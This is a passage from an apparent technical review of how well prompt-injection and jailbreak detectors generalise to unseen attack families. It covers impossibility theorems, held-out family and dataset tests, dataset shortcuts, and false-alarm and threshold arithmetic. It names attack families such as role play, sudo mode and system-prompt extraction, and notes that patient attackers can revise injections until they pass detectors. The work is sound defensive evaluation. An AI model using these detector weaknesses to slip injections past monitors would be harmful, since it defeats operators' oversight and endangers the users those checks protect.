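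For example, suppose an assistant only ever receives four texts. Texts 1 and 2 each make up 40% of benign inputs, and texts 3 and 4 each make up 10%. The detector scores each text by its benign frequency and flags the rare ones, 3 and 4, so its false-positive rate is 20%. If an attacker sends text 1 in 80% of attacks and text 3 in the other 20%, the detector also flags 20% of the attacks. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the scores of attacks and benign inputs have the same distribution.

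The theorem proves that undetectable distributions exist, but not that any of them is useful to an attacker. In the toy case, text 1 would have to work as an injection to be useful. The theorem also applies only to tests that examine one input at a time. An operator who looked at a whole day's traffic would notice that text 1 had become more common, although too late for the first victim. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a method's makers must specify which other distributions they mean to detect, because every score loses power against some of them.

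Their second result is that when P and Q overlap, meaning some inputs (such as the invoice sentence) can come from either, every test has a non-zero chance of error, even with perfect knowledge. A perfect model of benign traffic can then do worse than an inaccurate one. The best possible score against a particular Q is the ratio p(x) / q(x), the probability of the text among benign inputs divided by its probability among attacks. An inaccurate model of benign traffic that happens to track this ratio will beat the true p(x). Partial knowledge of attacks can therefore improve detection more than complete knowledge of ordinary email.

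Zhang and colleagues doubt that overlap is the problem for the image collections researchers usually test on. Models trained on pictures of clothing assign higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing, even though nobody would expect to find digits among clothing pictures. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the trained models. In prompt injection, however, the overlap is real for a detector that reads only the text. Adding the context could remove much of it, because the invoice sentence typed by the user and the same sentence found on a web page would then be different inputs.

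One could still hope that a detector would learn the boundary from enough benign examples if benign and hostile inputs never overlapped. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that this hope fails in several settings, and the paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), sets out the conditions. A learning algorithm receives n examples from the known distribution and none from the unknown one, and returns a detector. Detection is learnable over a collection of situations if a single algorithm satisfies, in every one of them,

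E[error of the returned detector − lowest error in its class] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows.

No algorithm can do this in all possible situations unless the class of detectors is trivial. Even if the known and unknown inputs never overlap, no algorithm can do it when three conditions hold: the class has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many inputs its detectors can label in every possible combination), every input is flagged by at least one detector in the class, and there is no limit on how many different inputs a detector in the class can accept. The paper describes the second condition as mild, and ordinary neural networks generally meet the first. The underlying difficulty is that a finite sample of benign texts is compatible with many possibilities. The texts between the examples could be harmless or they could be attacks, but the algorithm receives the same sample in both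 cases and so returns the same detector.

Fang and colleagues also prove positive results. If there are only finitely many possible inputs and one known class, detection without overlap is learnable, under mild assumptions, exactly when the learner can choose from almost every conceivable detector. Text of limited length is finite, but no real model can represent anywhere near that many detectors. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^512 = 10^2560 texts of that length, and 2 to the power of 10^2560 ways to divide them into flagged and passed. A network with 86 million 32-bit parameters has at most 2 to the power of 2.8 billion different settings.

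These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every situation, but a detector can still do well in a particular one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes when that is possible. It confirms that a lack of overlap between known and unknown inputs is not enough by itself, even if the number of examples needed may vary from case to case. It becomes enough if the two are also separated by at least a fixed distance τ. A simple algorithm then passes any input within τ of a benign example and flags the rest. It never passes an unknown input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the examples accumulate. A smooth probability density can replace the gap as the extra condition.

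The gap is a reasonable assumption for cats and airplanes, but an attacker has a reason to make injections resemble normal text. The caterer's email is an ordinary lunch menu with one added sentence, and a patient attacker can revise an injection to look more like normal text until it passes. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do well partly because the benchmarks have convenient properties. A detector tested on attacks that look nothing like its benign examples benefits from a gap that real attackers may not leave.

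Distance also has to be measured in some space, typically the internal features of a trained classifier. Li and colleagues argue that these features may not contain what distinguishes the unknown inputs. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs with a standard distance score. The AUC was 0.537, barely above guessing, because training had not required the network to tell a dog from a cat. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average with larger models. However, the directions that helped with one set of unknown images hurt with others, and choosing them requires examples of the inputs to be detected.

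The same paper criticises treating a classifier's uncertainty as a sign of novelty. Uncertainty measures how unclear the choice is between known labels, so it can be high for an ambiguous but ordinary input and absent for a wholly new one. A score of 0.5 from an injection classifier therefore doesn't show that a text uses a new technique, and a score near zero doesn't show that the text is of a known, safe kind. The experiments used images, but the objection concerns what classifiers learn in training, so it should hold for text too.

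### Detecting the effect instead of the form

A defender can reply that attackers aren't free to send any input in the acceptance region A, because an injection achieves nothing unless it changes what the model does. Let M be the set of inputs that divert the model from the user's task. A successful, undetected attack must lie in both A and M. If the defender can measure this diversion directly and flag every input that causes it, no input lies in both sets, however novel its wording. This is the best reason to expect a detector to generalise to unseen attack families. It is compatible with the theorems because it supplies the assumption that Zhang and colleagues call for, a statement of which inputs the detector is supposed to find.

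It is hard to measure how far an input pulls a model away from its task, because benign inputs also change what the model does, and some, such as a grammar tool's advice, are supposed to. A score taken from the model's internals is only a proxy for departure from the task, and a proxy that worked on past attacks may fail on a new one or against an attacker who optimises against it.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector on this principle. It covers jailbreaks of models that accept images as well as text, so it is indirect evidence about prompt injection. At each layer of the protected model, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the model represents the input as unsafe. The detector keeps the layers at which this classifier is at least 90% accurate and strings their probabilities into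 a list, S. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it, learns to reproduce such lists from 320 safe inputs. If Ŝ is the restored list, the anomaly score is

δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²,

and the detector flags the input if δ exceeds a threshold. Jailbreaks should restore badly. On average their lists lie between those of safe inputs and those of openly harmful requests, as if the disguise had only partly worked inside the model.

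The detector was trained on none of the six jailbreak methods in the test, yet its average AUC was between 0.97 and 0.98 on each of three models. On one model, LLaVA, it also scored attacks higher than unfamiliar benign questions. Questions about art, computer science and mathematics had average scores from 0.03 to 0.11, compared with 0.10 for ordinary safe test inputs and at least 0.48 for each kind of attack. The perfect detector of unfamiliarity in the table would do worse, because it flags every unfamiliar benign input.

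Liang and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores of about 100 safe inputs, so about one benign input in ten should score above it. In the invented traffic above, that would be roughly 1,000 false alarms among 9,975 benign inputs. Because the percentile is estimated from only about 100 scores, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. The detector catches most attacks at this threshold. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.89 and 0.96 for every attack and model. If the test has equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, a detector that catches every attack and flags a tenth of the benign inputs scores 2 / 2.1, or about 0.95.

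At a false-positive rate of 1%, average recall fell to 49% on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen2.5-VL and 72% on CogVLM. For one attack, MML, recall was zero on all three models, although the AUC for that attack on LLaVA was 0.96. Both figures can be correct if a few benign inputs score higher than every MML attack, and the researchers show a benign request for programming help that scored higher than one MML attack. The benign set has only 517 items, so the 1% threshold depends on at most five of them and the exact recall figures are fragile. Still, competing methods had even lower average recall at that rate, so a strict limit on false positives is difficult for this whole group of methods.

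Liang and colleagues say that their method needs no attack data. It uses no examples of jailbreak techniques, but its layer classifiers learn from 100 pairs of safe and openly harmful requests, and removing these classifiers hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tried. The detector is therefore trained on the kind of request that jailbreaks are used to get answered. The choice of harmful examples seems to matter fairly little, since a different collection gave almost the same results. A detector for prompt injection can't rely on harmful content in this way, because an injected instruction may concern invoices or the weather, and its topic doesn't reveal that it is hostile. The researchers also leave open what would happen if an attacker deliberately manipulated the internal representations.

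Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection (ZEDD), the method of Sekar and colleagues, looks for the effect in a text's meaning. It converts a suspect email x′ and a clean version x into lists of numbers, f(x′) and f(x), and computes the drift between them:

drift = 1 − f(x) · f(x′) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖).

The drift is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. A high value suggests that the suspect email contains something the clean one lacks.

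In the experiment, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote the clean version of each injected email, with instructions to keep the original task and remove the malicious part. A newly arrived email has no clean version, so an operator would need a model to write one, and that model would have to recognise the injection to leave it out. If it missed a new technique and copied the injection into the clean version, the drift would be small and ZEDD would let the attack through. Detection therefore depends partly on the rewriting step, which the experiment didn't test on unfamiliar techniques.

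The researchers tuned the embedding models on about 12,000 of their roughly 172,000 pairs. The injected emails for tuning and testing shared the same attack categories and all came from one public competition, and the researchers kept only English ones containing the word "system". On this narrow range of emails, recall was 82% with the smallest embedding model and between 94% and 95% with the other three.

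ZEDD's threshold also fits the test unusually well. The procedure sets the threshold to flag about half of all inputs, subject to a cap on false alarms, and almost exactly half of the 51,603 test pairs contained an injection. Attacks are rare in a real mailbox, so flagging half the mail would be an unsuitable target, and the operator would have to rely on the cap. The cap was 3%, but the reported false-positive rates run from 1.7% to 5.5%. These rates also conflict with other figures in the paper. For the Mistral model, a precision of 96.6% and a recall of 94.5% on evenly divided data imply a false-positive rate of about 3.3%, but the paper reports 2.3%. This discrepancy is too small to have much effect on the claim about rewordings.

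## Experiments that hold out attack families or whole datasets

Researchers can't collect attacks that don't exist yet, but they can keep a known attack family out of a detector's training data and then test whether the detector flags it. This is the most direct laboratory test of the unseen-family claim, and the published results are close to perfect. Max Fomin of Zenity, a security vendor, got much weaker results in *When Benchmarks Lie* when he held out whole datasets instead of attack families.

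### Leaving out one family at a time

In a leave-one-family-out test, the researcher sorts the attacks into K families, F₁ to F_K, and sets aside some benign inputs for testing. For each family Fᵢ, the researcher trains a new detector on the other K − 1 families and the remaining benign inputs, then computes

recallᵢ = (attacks in Fᵢ that this detector flags) / (all attacks in Fᵢ).

The held-out benign inputs give the false-positive rate. The test produces K detectors, none of which is the final product, because a maker will normally train the product on all K families. The recall figures estimate how well that product would detect attacks from family K + 1.

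Hawkins and colleagues ran this test on jailbreaks with BERT, a small language model they fine-tuned as a classifier. In an ordinary test with random splits, its recall was 98.3%. They then held out the five families with enough examples.

| Held-out family | Broad type | Examples labelled by hand | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role play | Pretending | 112 | 96% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 38 | 100% |
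| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 34 | 96% |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 22 | 100% |
| Ethical appeal | Ethical appeal | 10 | 92% |

Recall was lowest for ethical appeal, the family least like the others, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that more distinctive strategies are less likely to be detected. That is plausible, but the trend depends largely on one small family. A miss rate of 8% is two prompts in 25, so a few different prompts could have changed how the families ranked.

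The labelling errors mentioned earlier probably made the test easier, because they could leave members of the held-out family in the training data and put prompts from familiar families in the test set. Even so, the small drop from 98% to 92% is reasonable evidence that a text classifier can catch a jailbreak strategy it wasn't trained on, at least when the prompts come from the same collections.

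*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports even better figures for AdvGuard. This detector looks only for attempts to extract the hidden instructions that an operator gives to a model, and it looks for them across a series of queries. A text classifier first checks each query alone. AdvGuard then links each query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, so that repeated attempts form a cluster. A statistical test picks out unusually large or tightly linked clusters, and a small neural network classifies them.

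The network receives the strength and arrangement of the links but not the words. That is a good reason to expect it to generalise, since an attacker who keeps rephrasing one request will produce a similar cluster whatever the wording. When each of four attack families was held out in turn, the network had 100% recall on three and 99.9% on the fourth, a mean of 99.98%, with no false positives. Each test had about 1,000 attack clusters, so the network missed one cluster in the fourth test.

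The four families are attack methods from the research literature, and the prompt sets the researchers released for them contain many related queries. The test therefore shows that the network can handle a new method that also produces many related queries. It can't show whether the network would detect an extraction attempt that succeeds in one or two queries, and Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions may escape early detection.

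AdvGuard also did better on the held-out families than in the paper's main test, where recall was as low as 91.1% and the false-positive rate as high as 3.4%. Detectors don't normally do better on attacks missing from their training data. The held-out test was probably easier because it used ready-made clusters in equal numbers, while in the main test AdvGuard had to assemble the clusters from a stream in which nine in ten queries were benign. The benign training and test examples were also separate parts of a single pool.

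### Unseen wording is not an unseen family

A test can hold out a lot of text without holding out an attack family. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) presents DeFuse, a detector for indirect injections that take effect only when a later condition is met. DeFuse divides a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, scores each window with a linear classifier, and uses the highest window score as the document's score. The training attacks come from a generator that combines sentence patterns, opening phrases, condition words, triggers and requested actions. Even without the opening phrases, it can produce about 800,000 combinations.

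To test on unseen attacks, the researchers used 70% of each of the five lists of parts for training and 30% for testing, and repeated this with ten different splits. They also removed test attacks that matched training text. However, every training and test attack is a conditional injection, and the researchers note that the split separates wordings but not the attackers' goals. The result therefore supports the rewording claim.

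DeFuse's AUC was 0.9999 on bare attack sentences. When the researchers placed each attack in the middle of a 100-word email, AUC fell to 0.977, and DeFuse caught 88.0% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 4.7%. Recall varied between the ten splits, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Szczepaniak and colleagues say readers should not take the 0.9999 as a figure for real use, because an AUC that close to 1 could result from either generalisation or a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the data was collected.

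The researchers had found such a shortcut in an earlier version of a related benchmark. Its attack examples were isolated sentences with a median length of about 20 words, while the benign documents had a median of about 120. A classifier could get almost every answer right by measuring length. In the later version, they inserted every attack into an ordinary document so both classes had similar lengths.

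In the same benchmark, some supposedly unseen attacks overlapped with the training data. The researchers had given each pair an identifier to keep related examples on the same side of the split, but the generator reused sentences under different identifiers. They found and removed 131 of the 1,998 conditional-injection test examples for this reason. The 2,002 ordinary-injection test examples contained only 927 distinct requests, and every one also appeared in the training data, either word for word or with one text containing the other. The researchers therefore declined to report detection figures for the retrained detectors on ordinary injections. A tester who checked only the identifiers, and not the text, could easily have published a near-perfect score.

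### How much a few families can prove

High recall on held-out families says something about other families only if there are enough of them. Suppose a detector catches a share θ of all the families that attackers might use, where "catches" means that its recall on the family exceeds a level fixed in advance, such as 90%. If a tester draws n families at random, the chance that the detector catches all of them is θⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of θ at which this perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

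θⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 0.05^(1/n).

| Families tested, all caught | 95% lower bound on the share of families caught |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Hawkins and colleagues' classifier reached at least 90% recall on all five families, but five successes are too few to rule out a detector that would miss almost half of all families. If a buyer required 95% recall, ethical appeal would count as a failure, and with four successes out of five, the lower bound on the share of families caught would be only 34%. At the 90% requirement, treating the three privilege-escalation families as one would leave three successes out of three and a lower bound of 37%.

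AdvGuard's four families give a bound of 47%. The thousand or so attack clusters in each test make the recall for the held-out family precise, but they don't add to the number of families. DeFuse's test held out no family, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

To claim with 95% confidence that a detector catches 95% of families, its maker would need to test it on 59 held-out families without a single failure. Even the 21 jailbreak categories mentioned earlier would support a lower bound of only 87%, if the detector caught them all. Dividing existing families more finely would increase their number, but the formula treats each family as an independent draw, and closely related families aren't independent.

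The formula also assumes that future families resemble a random draw from the tester's pool. Hawkins and colleagues chose their families because they were numerous, which probably favours techniques that many people have copied and discussed. An attacker who adapts to the detector will choose techniques that evade it. The share of future families that a detector catches could therefore be lower than the bound.

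### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher trains a detector on all datasets but one and tests it on the one left out. That dataset may differ from the rest in its sources, formatting and labelling rules as well as its attacks. Researchers in other areas of machine learning used this test before Fomin applied it to detectors of malicious prompts.

He gathered 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover jailbreaks, indirect injections, attempts to extract secrets and plain requests for harmful content, along with benign emails and everyday instructions. He merged two password-extraction datasets that used the same system prompt, which left 17 to hold out one at a time. His main detector was the Llama-3.1-8B probe described earlier, which reads the activations at the end of the user's message.

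For comparison, he ran ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the data together, divides it into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. The probe had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation, meaning it ranked a random attack below a random benign input about once in 250 pairs. With the datasets held out, its AUC was 0.912, or about one such error in 11 pairs.

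| Protected model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two figures in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the three numbers is slightly off.) The gap appeared in every model, but the cross-validation scores didn't indicate its size, since all four are between 0.996 and 0.999. For each model, Fomin chose the layer and reading position with the best held-out accuracy. A developer facing new data couldn't make that choice, so the held-out figures may be slightly too high.

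Results for individual datasets varied much more. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allowed a comparison between accuracy on new examples from a dataset used in training and accuracy when that dataset was left out of training. For the password-extraction data, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. For a mixed dataset called jayavibhav, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, but for another, safeguard, only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

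The three collections of indirect injections are the most relevant to an agent that reads email. When held out, InjecAgent, which places attacks in tool responses, had a recall of 98.9%, and LLMail, a collection of emails from an attack competition, had a recall of 71.4%. Accuracy on BIPIA, which embeds instructions in emails, code and tables, was 63.1%. The order of difficulty varied by model, since recall on InjecAgent was zero with Qwen-3.5-2B. All these figures use a score threshold of 0.5.

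### Learning the source instead of the attack

Fomin suspected that the probe was partly recognising where a text came from. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign texts, so identifying any of those datasets is enough to get the label right. Given the dataset sizes and attack shares in his paper, a detector that used only the source of each text, and always gave the more common label for that source, would be right about 90% of the time.

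To test whether sources are recognisable, he trained a second classifier to name the dataset each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, while always naming the largest dataset would have been right 14% of the time. The classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, in which each entry ideally corresponds to one concept. With the original activations, which the main probe used, it was right 89.1% of the time.

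On five datasets that contain substantial numbers of both attacks and benign texts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was held out, so the single-class datasets don't explain the whole drop. The overall gap of 8.4 points may understate the problem, because some benign datasets were so easy in both tests that they pulled the average gap toward zero.

Szczepaniak and colleagues observed a shortcut developing during training. They fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2 on attacks embedded in texts from eight sources. After the first pass through the training data, it flagged none of the benign Wikipedia text. It flagged 31% after the second pass and 47% after the third, while the false alarm rate for every other source stayed at or below 3%. A second text classifier, PIGuard, ended up flagging 39% of the benign Wikipedia text.

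A developer looking only at overall results would have missed this, because Prompt Guard 2's F1 score across all sources was higher after the third pass than after the first. The version with the best score was the one that flagged almost half of the Wikipedia text. The researchers also retrained a probe with only 4,097 parameters on the same data, and it flagged 0.3% of the Wikipedia text. They suggest that the shortcut comes from fine-tuning a whole text classifier rather than from a flaw in the data. That explanation is plausible, but two classifiers and one probe are too few to establish a general rule.

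Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts inside his detectors. Let wⱼ be the weight that a detector trained on all the data gives to feature j, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ the weight after he removes dataset i and trains again. His retention score is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A feature with a score near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A score near zero means the feature mattered only because a particular dataset was present. For example, a feature with a weight of 2.0 in the full detector but 0.1 without the password dataset has a score of at most 0.05. A negative score means that removing a dataset reversed the sign of the feature's weight.

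He classed a feature as a shortcut if its score was below 0.5. On Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 44% on Gemma. The Llama share depends strongly on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts would have seemed sound in a simpler check, because they were active much more often on attacks than on benign texts. One of them retained only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset.

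Removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 point. Fomin attributes this to redundancy between the removed features and the remaining ones, and he doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. The detector may have other shortcuts that the method didn't find, but much of the gap could also arise because the held-out datasets contain attacks and benign texts that are hard to classify without similar training examples.

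### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

If information about the source were the whole problem, suppressing it should help. Fomin tried seven standard methods, six on Llama and the last one below on Gemma. Changes in the held-out result are in percentage points.

| Method | What it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the detector so that a second classifier can't tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
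| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Reweighting by dataset size | Gives examples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Milder reweighting by size | Does the same using the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Reweighting by category | Balances the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances attacks and benign texts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
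| Removing shortcut features | Sets 22 identified shortcuts to zero | +0.7 |

None of these effects comes close to the 8-point gap. The comparison is rough because the effects appear to be changes in accuracy, while the gap is a difference in AUC. The tuning was also not exhaustive. Adversarial training, for example, had unstable effects on individual datasets, and Fomin does not rule out better settings.

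Subspace projection, which removes the directions that identify the dataset, is the most informative failure. It lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify the dataset must also have carried information about attacks. Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

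The overlap between the two kinds of information isn't surprising. Mentions of a secret password are a good sign both that a text comes from the password-extraction dataset and that it is an attempt to extract a password, so a method that removes the first clue also removes the second. Fomin describes his measurements as consistent with such an overlap but not as proof that it causes the gap.

### Why the two tests disagree

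To separate the effects of technique and source, suppose a researcher has collected both role-play and encoded attacks from each of two sources, a forum and a competition.

| Test | Attacks used for training | Attacks used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | Both techniques from both sources | New examples of the same |
| Family held out | Role play from both sources | Encoded attacks from both sources |
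| Dataset held out | Both techniques from the forum | Both techniques from the competition |
| Both held out | Role play from the forum | Encoded attacks from the competition |

Holding out the attack family makes the technique new, but the detector has still been trained on competition entries and may have learned to associate their layout with attacks. If the dataset is held out instead, the layout is new but both techniques were in the training data. Only the last test requires the detector to recognise a new technique in an unfamiliar setting, as it would have to if someone invented an attack and sent it to a company's mailbox. According to Fomin, an earlier probe called TaskTracker was tested on held-out types of attack from the same datasets, so its test belongs in the second row.

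Benign data matter as much as attacks. Szczepaniak and colleagues trained DeFuse on benign emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, and set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 5% on other Enron emails. On 100-word excerpts from four unfamiliar collections, the rate was between 5.5% and 8.5%. On full-length documents, it was 46% for Wikipedia and 84% for a collection of long government reports. The cause was mainly length. If each window has a chance p of a false alarm, a document with N independent windows has a chance of

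1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is 98% for p = 1% and N = 402, the number of windows in a 2,000-word document with an attack inserted. AUC for the government reports was still 0.994. A family hold-out that takes all its benign texts from Enron would not reveal this problem.

Fomin ran a test similar to the one in the last row of the invented example. He held out every dataset in a whole category of inputs and compared the accuracy with that of the ordinary dataset hold-out.

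| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign texts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall, accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points and AUC by a further 2.8, so most of the fall from cross-validation had already occurred when he held out single datasets. The drop was large for harmful requests because the two datasets in that category closely resemble each other, so when only one is held out, the other is a good substitute.

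The result for indirect injections is more surprising. When Fomin held out one of the three collections, training on the other two made a difference of only 0.7 points. On LLMail, the detector did 9.9 points better without the other two. Examples of the same general kind of attack from a different source apparently helped it little. Differences of a point or so mean little here, though, because the individual dataset figures elsewhere in the paper imply an average of about 68% for indirect injections, not 62.3%.

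Family hold-outs therefore probably overestimate how well a detector would handle a new technique in a new setting. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the unfamiliar source seems to account for more of the drop in performance than the unfamiliar category. This is uncertain because holding out a dataset removes some attack techniques from training along with the dataset's formatting.

Dataset hold-outs can also be too harsh. The held-out data may differ in ways that have nothing to do with attacks. Recall was 55.8% on a multilingual jailbreak dataset, for instance, and 42.8% on HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests. An operator who only wants to stop injections like the caterer's email wouldn't mind if the detector ignored those requests. Datasets may also define attacks differently, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about labels.

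Pooling the results could also widen the gap. Fomin computed the overall AUC by combining scores from 17 separately trained detectors, because a dataset with only attacks or only benign texts has no AUC of its own. If one detector generally scores texts higher than another, its benign texts may score above the other's attacks, even if each detector ranks its own inputs well. In cross-validation, the five detectors train on nearly the same mixture, so their scores should be easier to compare. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore reflect inconsistent scoring between detectors rather than poor recognition of attacks.

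Duplicate texts cause an error in the opposite direction. About 10.5% of the texts, all of them benign, have an exact copy in another dataset. When one dataset is held out, copies of some of its texts remain in training, which makes the test easier. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would widen the gap, if it changed anything. He also warns that the test understates the problem when datasets share a method of construction, and that it can err in either direction when the datasets don't resemble an operator's real traffic.

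The test also doesn't measure adversarial robustness. All the attacks existed before he built the detectors, and nobody revised them in response. A detector that performed as well on held-out datasets as in cross-validation could still fail against an attacker who tries new versions until one gets through.

A buyer can't run either test on a finished product, because both require training the detector again without part of its data. Fomin could only run existing products without retraining them. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 37.3% of the indirect injections and 0.4% of the benign texts, while his own probe, tested on held-out datasets, flagged 66.7% and 6.8%. The error rates differ too much to rank the two detectors directly, and Meta hasn't disclosed Prompt Guard 2's training data, which may include some of these texts. The maker of a commercial detector has to run the hold-out test and state which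 attack families, sources and benign texts it left out.

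## False alarms, fixed thresholds and confident misses

A detector can catch nearly every attack in a held-out family by flagging nearly everything. Md Anas Biswas of the University of Portsmouth built such a detector by accident while preparing the experiments in *Confidently Wrong*. He trained a classifier on short standalone prompts and ran it on documents, some of which contained an injected instruction. It flagged almost all of them, with or without an injection. If he had looked only at recall, he would have concluded that it generalised superbly. He saw from the false-positive rate, which was close to 100%, that it had learned to recognise unfamiliar documents. He discarded it and tested released products instead.

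### How many alerts are real

Few detectors fail so obviously, but even a small false-positive rate matters when attacks are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of alerts that are real, the precision, is then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a company's assistant receives a million inputs a day, 100 of which are attacks, and its detector has a recall of 90%. The detector catches 90 attacks a day whatever its false-positive rate, but each 0.1 percentage point in that rate adds about 1,000 false alarms a day.

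| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Real alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | about 1 in 2 |

If an analyst needs two minutes per alert, a 1% false-positive rate means 336 hours of work a day, which would take 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks at the same false-positive rate would still raise 100 false alarms for every attack it caught.

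In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated the same effect for a detector they had trained, which had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test data. If one input in ten is an attack, 89% of its alerts are real. The share falls to 43% if one in 100 is an attack, and 7% if one in 1,000 is.

An alert in this example is still useful, because it raises the chance that an input is an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112. An operator could pass the 10,089 flagged inputs to a slower, more accurate check, but that check would also have to recognise new attacks. If the software instead drops whatever the detector flags, the company loses 9,999 legitimate inputs a day.

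False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read many texts per task. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an agent that reads 20 harmless tool outputs has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Liu therefore also measured the share of harmless tasks in which a detector flagged at least one output.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why a usable detector needs an extremely low false-positive rate. The requirement is strictest for a model provider that screens all its customers' traffic, because much of that traffic is ordinary chat, where users have little reason to attack themselves. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the paper's detector caught 65.3% of injections and Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 9.4%. In the million-input example, about one alert in 16 from the paper's detector would be real, compared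 with one in 107 from Prompt Guard. The comparison favours the paper's detector, though, because the researchers fine-tuned it on the training portion of the benchmark they used for the test.

### Why the threshold has to come first

Choosing a threshold is part of building a detector. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 0.6 because 1% of benign inputs score at least that high. A tester then tries a new family of attacks that all score between 0.3 and 0.5, and the detector catches none of them. The developer lowers the threshold to 0.3, and recall on that family rises to 100%.

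The family is no longer unseen, because the maker has used it to adjust the tool, and the next new family might score 0.2. The false-positive rate has also gone up, perhaps to 12%. If the maker advertises the new recall alongside the old false-positive rate of 1%, it is combining results from two different thresholds, and the detector doesn't achieve both at either one. To avoid this, the maker has to freeze the threshold before anyone scores the unseen attacks, and report both error rates at that threshold.

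An operator can legitimately set the threshold on benign inputs before testing any attacks, for example by choosing one that flags 1% of a sample of its own harmless email. A researcher who sets the threshold on the same benign inputs used to report the false-positive rate gives the detector a milder advantage. Liu did this when measuring recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and acknowledges that it favours the detectors because an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance.

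Some published tests give a detector a different threshold for each dataset or don't disclose the threshold. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) respond to both practices by using one threshold for 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 examples. They choose the threshold with the highest F1 score among those that keep false positives at or below 1%. When they compare their detector with a competitor, they adjust the threshold to match the competitor's published false-positive rate, so neither detector gains from flagging more inputs.

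Using one fixed threshold prevents tuning for each dataset, but the threshold is still chosen using examples from the same 16 benchmarks. A detector can also meet an overall false-alarm limit of 1% while performing badly on one kind of input. For example, a detector that flags 45 of 9,000 ordinary texts and 45 of 300 security memos has an overall rate just under 1%, but it flags 15% of the memos.

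A frozen threshold is valid only for the version of the detector it was set on. Shire and Kim trained one of their classifiers five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The threshold that gave the best F1 score on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Performance barely differed between the five versions, but a threshold carried over from one to another could be badly misplaced. A maker who retrains a detector every week therefore needs to reset the threshold and remeasure the false-positive rate each time.

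### Carrying one threshold to other data

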